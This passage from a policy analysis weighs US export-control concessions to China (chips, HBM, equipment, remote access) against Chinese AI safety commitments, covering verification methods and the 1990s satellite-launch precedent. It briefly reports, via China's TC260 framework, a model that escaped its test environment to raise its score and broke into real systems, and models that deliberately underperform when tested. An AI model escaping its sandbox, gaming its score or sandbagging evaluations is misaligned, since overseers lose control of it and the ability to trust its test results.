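Forecasts of Chinese HBM production vary widely. IFP used a projection that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers guessed that Chinese companies would make about 7 million, enough for 600,000 chips at a 70 percent success rate. It calls them "dies", which are the single layers in a stack, but the arithmetic only works for whole stacks. In Epoch AI's later model, only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use Chinese HBM. Downing's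 report also suggests that the highest forecast was too optimistic.

Foreign HBM would raise Huawei's output roughly in proportion, as long as Chinese factories could supply enough processors. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory alone. By its estimate, smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers would raise this to about 11 million, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's production. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Legal purchases of that size are also hard to imagine, since they would come close to Nvidia's expected supply. But in the same model, legal imports equal to the Chinese supply would double Huawei's output.

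Imported HBM stacks could be inside working chips within months. If the United States then stopped the exports, those chips would keep working, and any spare stacks could still go into new ones. The 2024 stockpile has supported Huawei's production for about two years since the control began. A snapback clause, which restores a restriction automatically after a breach, would leave China with a much smaller stockpile if it took effect at once, without nine months of warnings. Nvidia imports might weaken the cycle between Huawei and its customers, but HBM imports would strengthen it, because every imported stack would go into a Chinese chip.

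### Chipmaking equipment

Feith thinks the equipment controls may be the most important. Finished chips give China computing power now, whereas chipmaking machines would let it produce its own chips for years and eventually sell them abroad.

The machines China most lacks are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. Without them, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, prints its finest circuits with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) tools, exposing the same layer several times. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the process Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chip fits about 224 million. In 2025, IFP cited estimates that 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's AI chips were usable, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell.

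Huawei appears to have designed its 2026 chips around this weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that on Huawei's own roadmap the new chip is less powerful than its previous best, which may mean that Chinese factories are struggling. Epoch AI offers a more detailed explanation. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors for the Ascend 910C, while the Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. Huawei therefore probably chose smaller pieces of silicon, which are less likely to contain a defect.

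How much China would gain from looser equipment controls depends on the machine. More DUV tools would mainly let it make more of the chips and memory it can already produce, whereas EUV tools would also let it make better ones. Loosening controls on machines for hybrid bonding would add very little, because China can already import most of them. Hybrid bonding joins layers of silicon directly, and Huawei plans to use it to stack processors. The American controls do, however, cover the equipment that fills the vertical connections between layers with metal.

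The benefits of easing equipment controls would arrive slowly, because factories have to install the machines and learn to run them with few defects. One analysis cited by AI Frontiers found that CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand, so easing the controls would matter most from about 2028. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 alone. By comparison, exporting one million H200s to China would add 1 million H100-equivalents once. Easing the equipment controls would remove an obstacle to Epoch's scenario but would not guarantee it.

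Feith argues that China's drive for self-reliance does not depend on export controls, because China came to dominate industries such as batteries and solar power without facing comparable ones. This responds to the common objection that China will build its own chipmaking machines anyway and that the controls only make it hurry. The history of lithography also suggests that building them would take China a long time. The Dutch company ASML sold its first commercial immersion DUV tools, which print through a film of water, in 2003, and TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with much more advanced versions in 2018. In 2025, IFP wrote that Chinese companies were reportedly still testing a prototype for 28-nanometre chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030.

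Loosening the equipment controls would be the hardest concession to reverse. China would keep the machines and its engineers' experience of running them. The United States could cut off parts and maintenance, with help from the allies that make many of the machines. AI Frontiers recommends doing this for the ASML machines already in China. It expects the machines to deteriorate over time, so the factories could keep producing for a while and look for replacement parts.

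### Remote access

Chinese companies have rented American chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and even Virginia, according to Feith's testimony. In November 2026, BIS capped such rentals at the equivalent of only 200 B300s.

Relief could give Chinese developers time on Nvidia's newest chips sooner than any of the other concessions would. They could start as soon as a data centre had free capacity, without waiting for deliveries or building a power supply. The gain is hard to estimate because Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing power exclude chips rented abroad, and the amount on offer would depend on how many data centres had room.

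Washington could end a Chinese company's access to rented chips almost immediately by withdrawing the data centre's licence, but the company would keep whatever it had already made with them. A laboratory that had finished training a model could download the weights and run them in China on its own hardware, though it would need new computing power to train a successor. Losing the chips would do more immediate damage to a company that used them to serve customers every day.

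This only works if the chips' owner will obey the order. Feith told the Senate that subsidiaries of Chinese companies had apparently bought Blackwell servers for their own sites in Malaysia and Singapore, through a gap that opened when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued guidance against such purchases in May 2026. A Chinese owner could keep using those servers until the local government intervened.

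Remote access is the easiest concession to withdraw, but only if the chips stay where they are supposed to be and inspectors can find them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing processors went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

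### Does computing power limit Chinese AI?

These figures would matter less if Chinese developers could do without the hardware. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It gives three reasons: smugglers get round the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for computing power, and countries benefit from AI by using it, which does not always require the largest model.

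The evidence for smuggling is strong, but the scale of it is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI first added up publicly alleged cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming the known cases were about a quarter of the total. As a check, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on guesses about hidden trade.

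Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. A mismatch in customs records may be separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

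Smuggling weakens the controls considerably. In IFP's model, it reduces the American advantage in new computing power from 31 times to about 12 times. But one million legal H200s would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled by the end of 2025. Some smuggled chips also cost about twice the manufacturer's price, which companies would be unlikely to pay if they already had enough computing power.

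Chatham House's second argument relies on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. DeepSeek did this by using memory more efficiently and by training on synthetic data, which is produced by other models. Chatham House is right that a shortage of chips did not prevent this. But efficient methods also help a laboratory with more chips to train a still larger model or run more experiments. These methods spread quickly when published, and DeepSeek publishes its models' weights.

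DeepSeek has also had trouble doing without American hardware. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips, failed to complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia. It has since made progress in running finished models on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips and plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre to run its models. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

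The best evidence against Chatham House's view comes from Chinese companies. Feith cites leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent who have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their AI ambitions. These executives may have reasons to exaggerate, such as explaining why they trail American rivals or pressing for looser controls. Their companies' orders are more persuasive, since they are ordering Huawei's chips faster than Huawei can make them. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

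Its third argument, about putting AI to use, supports the controls as much as it undermines them. Smaller models can do many jobs cheaply, but serving millions of people at once still takes many chips. A country can therefore have a model close to the best in the world but too few chips to offer it widely. The strength of Chinese models shows that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier, but more hardware could still be valuable to China because laboratories also use chips for experiments and for serving customers.

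The four concessions differ most in how long their effects would last:

| Concession | What China lacks | What relief would add | How soon | What remains if Washington reverses course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Powerful chips in large numbers | About 264,000 B300-equivalents per million H200s; much more if Blackwell chips were included | On installation | Delivered chips, which work for years but lose relative value |
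| HBM | Large-scale production of modern stacks | About 20,000 to 26,000 B300-equivalents per million stacks, in Chinese chips | Within months | Finished chips and any stockpiled memory |
| Chipmaking equipment | EUV tools, and enough advanced DUV and memory tools | Lasting capacity to make more chips, and better ones with EUV | Over several years | Machines and know-how, though the machines need parts and maintenance |
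| Remote access | Large-scale use of the newest American chips | Whatever capacity data centres abroad can offer | Almost at once | Trained models and research results, but no use of the chips |

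## What could China promise, and how could the promise be checked?

China would get hardware it could use for years in exchange for a promise about its future conduct. The promise would be worth little if it repeated existing Chinese rules, or if the United States could not find out in time that China had broken it.

### What China already requires

China's binding rules mostly apply to services. Under its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and file with regulators before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data and algorithms. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that these duties depend on a company offering a public service. A company that only publishes a model's weights may not clearly be providing one.

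TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, describes the gravest risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which is guidance and does not bind companies. The framework covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire outside resources without permission. According to Zhao, it also recommends that developers validate safety during training, but it does not give independent evaluators a right to observe this.

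The framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. By that reasoning, easing the controls would itself be a safety measure, and Beijing could argue that it owed less in return.

China is closer to binding rules on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

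Some of what China might offer would restate existing policy. Xi's November remark to Trump about human control, as worded in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), closely matches a line in TC260's framework from September. A promise to assess public chatbots before launch would also add little. New commitments would have to cover what China's current rules leave out, such as weights published without a service, models a company uses only in-house, and sharing test results with a foreign government.

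### Promises that outsiders can check

Some commitments need no foreign inspectors. One concerns the alert channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical sentences in which the White House and China's State Council announced the channel. In November, Bessent said each country would use it to report serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), published by the news agency Report.

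China would violate this commitment by staying silent about an incident. TC260's framework mentions reports of a model that escaped its test environment to improve its score and broke into real systems. If a Chinese model did this to a foreign company, the victim or an intelligence agency might trace the attack within days or months. But if the incident stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, the US government might learn of it only from an employee, if at all.

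Beijing might also stay silent about a problem because it did not know of it. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply the information an AI safety channel needs. China's government has broad power over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities.

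China could promise that its developers will publish the results of agreed tests before they release a model. Anyone would notice on release day if the results were missing, but false results would take longer to expose. If the developer publishes the weights, foreign researchers can download the model and repeat the tests within days or weeks, which makes Chinese open-weight models easier to check than closed American ones.

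For a closed model, the developer would have to prove that the model it tested is the one it sells. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a protected area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The chip could confirm that the weights match without revealing them, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state. Even accurately reported results can mislead, because some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test, as TC260 acknowledges.

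Violations of a promise to withhold dangerous open-weight models would be the easiest to see, because the weights would appear online and foreign laboratories could start testing them the same day. By then it would be too late to undo the damage, and TC260 itself notes that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards. The developer might also blame a leak, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

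### How long a release commitment has

The two governments would have only a few months to stop a particular capability from spreading. Mallaby estimated in 2026 that Chinese models trail American ones by three to six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Both estimates concern general ability, and a Chinese model could reach a particular dangerous capability earlier or later.

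Suppose an American laboratory finds that its new model substantially helps users make a biological weapon. Within three to six months, a Chinese company might be able to publish an equivalent. Before then, the two governments would have to agree that the capability was dangerous enough to withhold, and Chinese regulators would have to test the Chinese model and stop its release. The governments could not negotiate the whole arrangement in that time, since they needed about four months, from the May summit to late September, just to agree on an alert channel.

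Mallaby was already worried about Mythos in May 2026. By his estimate, a Chinese laboratory would have a comparable model by November at the latest. A commitment signed in December might therefore be too late to cover hacking skills at that level, but it could still cover whatever American laboratories have built since.

If China withheld the weights of such models, the benefit would last until a developer somewhere else published a model like them. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped advancing, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. American companies would have to accept the same rule, since they also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B.

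### Promises that require access

It is much harder to check whether a laboratory protects its weights from thieves. Outsiders cannot see poor security, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. The laboratory might discover the theft months later, when the model turned up elsewhere, or not at all. An American auditor could find weaknesses sooner but would then know how to break in, so China would have good reason to refuse the audit. The commitment also means little for a company that publishes its weights, so it would matter mainly once Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed.

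China could also promise to report large training runs, the long computations that produce new models. A company would violate this by hiding a run or understating its size. Without access to the data centre, the United States might have only satellite images, intelligence or the finished model as evidence. A run can take only weeks or months, so the model could easily be finished before anyone noticed the run.

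Inspectors with access could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. They would multiply the number of chips by the hours available, subtract the chip-hours of work the operator can prove, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At half their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, these chips need about 281,000 chip-hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of its chip-hours to rule out a single run of that size.

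Limits on training are the hardest commitment to check, because even one hidden run is a violation. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would be severe, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level but a week to reach the level that requires approval.

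The limit would weaken as developers learned to train the same model with fewer operations, so Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better algorithms. To check compliance, governments would have to monitor researchers' work through interviews and whistleblowers, which is very different from counting chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

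### Counting and locating chips

Both reporting and limits depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (November 2024) rate all the methods below as highly feasible, so their estimates of the time and access each method requires are more informative than the ratings.

| Method | Development time | What the monitored country must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | Declarations from every data centre |
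| Checking the number and identity of chips | Under 1 year | Inspectors inside the data centre |
| Monitoring entrances and perimeters | Under 2 years | Joint monitoring of what goes in and out |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years | Connected chips with a well-protected key |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Seals, cameras or other checks on the hardware |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Nothing |

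To start a registry, each country declares its data centres and the chips in them. Owners then report every sale or move, and inspectors compare the records with the chips on site. They do not have to check every chip. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling the list cannot reveal chips that the country never declared, and millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone kept a central record.

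A location check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further.

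Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, that this method of locating chips can place one within tens to hundreds of miles. That can reveal whether chips sold to Malaysia are now in China. But if Washington allows chips to be sold to China, it needs to know which building they are in and who is using them, and this method cannot distinguish a company's data centre from a military one in the same city.

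Burga thinks advanced chips can already do this, and his draft rule would give chip companies only 60 days to prepare. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take years because they are planning for a state opponent, while Burga is mainly concerned with smugglers, who can easily disconnect a chip but would struggle to fake its location. A state that has the chips might extract their private keys and make them appear to be somewhere else, so Burga would not sell even specially protected chips to China.

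### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could start with little new technology by counting the chips, installing their own cameras and watching what enters and leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart point to nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for this kind of monitoring. Inspectors could tell that the chips had stayed in place, but not whether the operator was using them to train a forbidden model.

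One way to check how an operator has used its chips is to have it record the jobs they run, then have inspectors rerun a sample of those jobs in a data centre that both countries trust. If the results match, the operator's records are probably accurate. But the operator would have to hand over code and model weights, and there is no obvious place where either country would feel safe leaving them.

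Limits on connections between chips would reveal less to inspectors, who could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. They could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between them. Chips training a large model usually have to exchange enormous amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, whereas answering written questions requires much less. The groups could therefore serve customers but not easily train a large model together.

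Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon. But the slow links might also prevent permitted work with images or video, and developers are looking for ways to train models with less communication. Measuring electricity use alone would be easier to evade. For example, an operator could slow a training run by 20 percent to make it resemble ordinary use.

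### Hardware that reports or limits its own use

A more ambitious method would put a second, secure processor beside each AI chip and seal both in an enclosure. The secure processor could record how much work the chip did, compare the chip's memory with the operator's declarations, or stop the chip from connecting to others. It could also require a licence that expires, so the AI chip would slow down or stop unless a regulator renewed the licence. Opening the enclosure would make the device destroy the chip.

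Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. For the simpler task of reporting location, they allow another year for production and installation. Building equally secure functions into the AI chip itself might take three to five years. Even the shorter estimates are several times longer than the Chinese lag, so an agreement reached in 2027 would have to rely at first on human inspectors and public evidence.

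Each country would also need to trust that the other had not hidden a way to control or spy on the device. Beijing has already alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each side could build its own secure processor and install both in every device. If the two processors disagreed, the device would lock. Each side could also make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open.

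Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors oversee the factories and take apart about one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this sampling would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. With 10,000, the chance would be almost 100 percent. But it would catch a single compromised device only 0.1 percent of the time, and they warn that one may be enough to steal a powerful model. The sampling therefore works much better against secret training, which needs many chips, than against theft.

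### Undeclared sites and Chinese-made chips

All these methods work best on chips that inspectors already know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: monitoring declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. It concludes that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to search.

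Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At half speed, 10,000 H100s could reach the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations, in about 28 hours. A company could therefore exceed the limit at a site that satellites might miss, and finish before an inspector could get there. Hidden sites also have fewer employees who might report them, and a Chinese employee who told a foreign government would take a great personal risk.

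Public records provide only a partial check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. These gaps are large compared with the 10,000 chips that could be enough to violate a training limit, although untraced owners are not necessarily hiding anything.

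Tracking new chips looks easier because few companies make them. Almost all leading AI chips depend on TSMC's factories, memory from three foreign companies and ASML's lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre and halt production at any factory they could not track.

Compliance would be harder to check for Chinese-made chips. SMIC can make Huawei's processors with machines it already has, and Huawei has reportedly begun shipping its own high-bandwidth memory. TSMC would have no record of these chips, and American officials could not add location checks or a secure processor to them. The United States would need China's permission to put inspectors in SMIC's factories.

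Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 production ranged from 62,000 to about 232,000 B300-equivalents, which suggests how little outsiders can see. The difference equals roughly 650,000 H100s, enough to fill 65 sites of the size that satellites might miss. Analysts made the forecasts at different times, which explains part of the gap, but it is still much too wide for verifying a training limit. Inspectors could narrow it by checking factory records and the number of working chips each factory produces.

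### Chips sold under the deal

American officials would know much more about chips that the United States sold as part of the exchange. Before shipment, the manufacturer could give them a list of every chip with its buyer and address. BIS already requires screening of remote users, and the licence could also require location checks, cameras and visits from inspectors. Manufacturers could add new security features before delivery. If Washington delivered the chips in stages, it could also withhold the next shipment when a buyer refused an inspection, which it cannot do with smuggled chips or Huawei's.

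But these chips would be only part of China's supply. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Huawei was expected to add another 880,000 in 2026. If the United States then sold China one million H200s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s, it could monitor roughly a quarter of the total. The share would be smaller if China also had other new chips or rented computing power abroad.

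The conditions also depend on China wanting the chips, since few sales would leave few chips to monitor. AsiaOne reported that Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for H200s. A laboratory could also use its inspected H200s to serve customers and train a forbidden model on Huawei chips elsewhere. The conditions would therefore show what the buyer did with American chips, but not whether China was keeping a national promise.

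Exports of HBM and chipmaking equipment would be harder to monitor, because the HBM would be built into Huawei's chips and the equipment would help China produce more chips that Washington could not track. Remote access would be the easiest concession to monitor, since the chips would stay outside China and the data centre's operator would know how much computing power each customer used. But the operator might not know what the customer was doing unless it could inspect the work.

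### What reciprocal inspection would require of American companies

If the commitments applied to both countries, American companies would have to declare where their AI chips were, admit Chinese or international inspectors to their data centres, and let them install cameras. To prove what the chips had done, the companies might also have to submit code and model weights so that the computations could be rerun. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments might come to guard this information as closely as the location of nuclear weapons.

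American companies would have to open more hardware to inspection because they have far more of it. They may also have more to lose, since China could learn from any secrets that leaked. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal. Connection limits would expose less than repeat runs, because inspectors could check the network without seeing a model. But the limits would make it harder for American companies to use the same chips for both training models and serving customers.

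Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a level of access similar to this for a different purpose. According to The Indian Express, he wants independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, with access similar to that of employees while a model is in training. A company that accepted them would already have some of the procedures for outside inspection, but it could still object to evaluators chosen by Beijing. China has not proposed independent monitors inside its companies, according to Outlook India, so this would be a new demand on both sides.

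The United States would also have to create at home some of the duties it wanted from China. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September does not require them to report safety problems to regulators. Lee and Hedlin add that the main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Without a reporting law and more testing capacity, the United States could break a reciprocal commitment because an American company had not told the government about a safety problem.

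## What has Washington obtained when it traded technology controls before?

The closest precedent is an exchange of US satellite launch licences for limits on Chinese missile sales. In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let Chinese rockets launch American-made satellites. Sending a satellite to a Chinese launch site counts as an export, so each launch needed a US licence. Over the next 12 years American officials granted, withheld and restored these licences, partly to discourage China from selling missiles.

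### Satellite launches and missile sales

China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, belonged to the same aerospace industry that built China's ballistic missiles, and its Long March rockets were developed from those missiles. *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers under U.S. Satellite Export Policy* (Kan, 2003), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles. The CIA found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

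Two American laws could block a launch. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports to China but let the president waive the ban case by case. Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects. The other law punished foreign organisations that sold technology restricted by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines from 1987. China was not a member of the MTCR, whose strictest limits apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres and so could deliver a nuclear weapon.

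In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions on China because it had sent Pakistan technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The sanctions blocked exports to China of missile technology, fast computers and most satellites meant for launch there. After Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November, China's foreign ministry said that China "intends to abide" by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In February 1992 China promised to follow the MTCR guidelines once the United States had lifted the sanctions, and Bush waived the sanctions in March.

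That September Bush decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China may have shipped complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November, possibly in retaliation. The Clinton administration concluded in August 1993 that China had sent M-11 equipment but not complete missiles, and imposed two-year sanctions on 11 Chinese organisations.

American aerospace companies began lobbying against the sanctions within two days. The State Department thought the sanctions covered all satellites, while the Commerce Department thought they covered none. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites, nine months before China promised anything in return.

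In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. American negotiators wanted this wording to cover the M-11. Without it, a seller could claim that a missile was below the limit because it fell short of 300 kilometres with a heavy warhead, even if it could fly farther with a lighter one. The United States waived the remaining sanctions in November.

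### The disputes over compliance

The two governments still disagreed about which goods China had promised to control. The MTCR has Guidelines, which set a common policy, and an Annex, which lists the items the policy covers. In 1996 the State Department said China had committed to both. By 2000, according to a Senate committee, the department had told Congress that China had accepted only the Guidelines. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2005) records both versions. If China had not accepted the Annex, it could sell an item listed there and deny that it had broken its commitment.

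Even when American officials knew of a sale, they could disagree about who in China was responsible. In 1996 the Washington Times revealed that a Chinese state company had sold Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The director of central intelligence said Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale. Commerce, Treasury and trade officials replied there was no solid proof. Sanctions could also have hurt Boeing and Westinghouse, which did business in China.

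China's leaders said they had not known about the magnets. The State Department imposed no sanctions and accepted China's new promise not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards. The CIA director later reported that China was the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the promise.

Meanwhile, the launch business grew. A 1995 agreement allowed China to launch up to 11 more satellites into geostationary orbit, and in 1996 Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to Commerce. In March 1998 a National Security Council official proposed a larger exchange, in which the United States would support China's membership in the MTCR, raise the launch quota and waive the Tiananmen restrictions for all future launches if China cooperated further on missiles. At a summit in June, China declined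 to join the MTCR but said it was "actively studying" the idea.

### The reaction in Congress

By then Congress was worried that the launches themselves were helping China build better missiles. In February 1996 a Long March rocket had exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm China's explanation for the failure, so Loral led a committee of engineers to review it. The committee sent its draft report to Chinese officials before consulting the State Department.

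Air Force analysts reportedly concluded that Loral and another satellite maker, Hughes, had helped China improve its missile guidance and had damaged national security. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought such transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". Loral denied providing missile guidance technology, and the Justice Department declined to bring charges. But Loral, Hughes, Boeing and Lockheed Martin agreed to settlements totaling $65 million over this and similar cases.

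In October 1998 Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department. It also declared that the president should not issue a blanket waiver, which had been part of the March proposal. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox finished its classified report that December and published a declassified version in May 1999. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats concluded unanimously that China's acquisitions of American technology over 20 years had harmed national security. Four experts at Stanford University published a critique of the report, but licensing had already become much harder. The administration refused a $450 million Hughes satellite project in February 1999, and a year later the State Department stopped processing licences for China.

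Tighter licensing also hurt American companies. Kan cites industry figures showing that the American share of orders for large communications satellites fell from 76 percent in 1997 to 45 percent in 2000. The industry blamed State Department licensing, though others blamed weak worldwide demand for part of its troubles.

### The last exchange

On November 21, 2000, China said it had no intention of helping any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It promised to publish a comprehensive list of the missile-related goods it would control. The United States agreed to discuss extending the launch agreement and to resume processing satellite licences, though it did not promise to approve any.

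On the same day, the State Department announced that Chinese organisations had supplied Pakistan with items from the MTCR's most serious category, which includes complete missiles. It waived the sanctions on the Chinese sellers but imposed them on the Pakistani buyers. Washington therefore made its most serious finding against China only after it had decided not to punish China for it.

The arrangement lasted just over nine months. In July 2001 Secretary of State Colin Powell confirmed that there were "outstanding issues" with China's compliance, and expert talks in August did not settle them. On September 1 the State Department imposed two-year sanctions on China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for sending missile technology to Pakistan. By law, the sanctions also applied to Chinese government activity in missiles, electronics, space systems and military aircraft, so they effectively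 blocked satellite exports to the whole industry. President George W. Bush did not waive them, and the launch agreement expired in December. China made four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none from 2000 to 2002.

| Exchange | What Washington conceded | What China promised | How Washington checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Waived the 1991 sanctions | To follow the MTCR guidelines | Intelligence | About 8 months until the suspected M-11 shipment; 17 months until new sanctions |
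| 1994 | Exempted commercial satellites, then waived the remaining 1993 sanctions | Not to export missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km | Intelligence, with a dispute over which goods the promise covered | Just over 5 years until Washington stopped processing licences, with repeated reports of violations |
| 2000 | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed licence processing | Not to help develop nuclear-capable missiles, and to publish a control list | Intelligence and expert talks | Just over 9 months until new sanctions |

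China eventually carried out part of what it had promised. In August 2002, two months before President Jiang Zemin met Bush, it published missile export regulations and a control list modelled on the MTCR's. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members did not admit it. This record is somewhat better than Senator Jesse Helms suggested in July 2001, when he wrote that China had honoured none of its pledges.

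But the new rules did not end the trade. Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015), a later edition of the 2005 report, found that China's weapons proliferation had persisted, with more ambiguous technical assistance rather than transfers of hardware. The Obama administration had sanctioned organisations in China 18 times since 2009.

The United States lifted sanctions three times in return for new versions of a promise China had already made. It might have obtained more if it had waited for evidence of compliance. The law required sanctions for missile transfers, so it should have worked much like a snapback clause. But officials first had to determine that a transfer had taken place, and American companies that would lose business from sanctions pressured them not to. A snapback clause in an AI agreement could fail in the same way if the officials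 who have to declare a violation would rather keep the agreement.

### Chip-design software and rare earths

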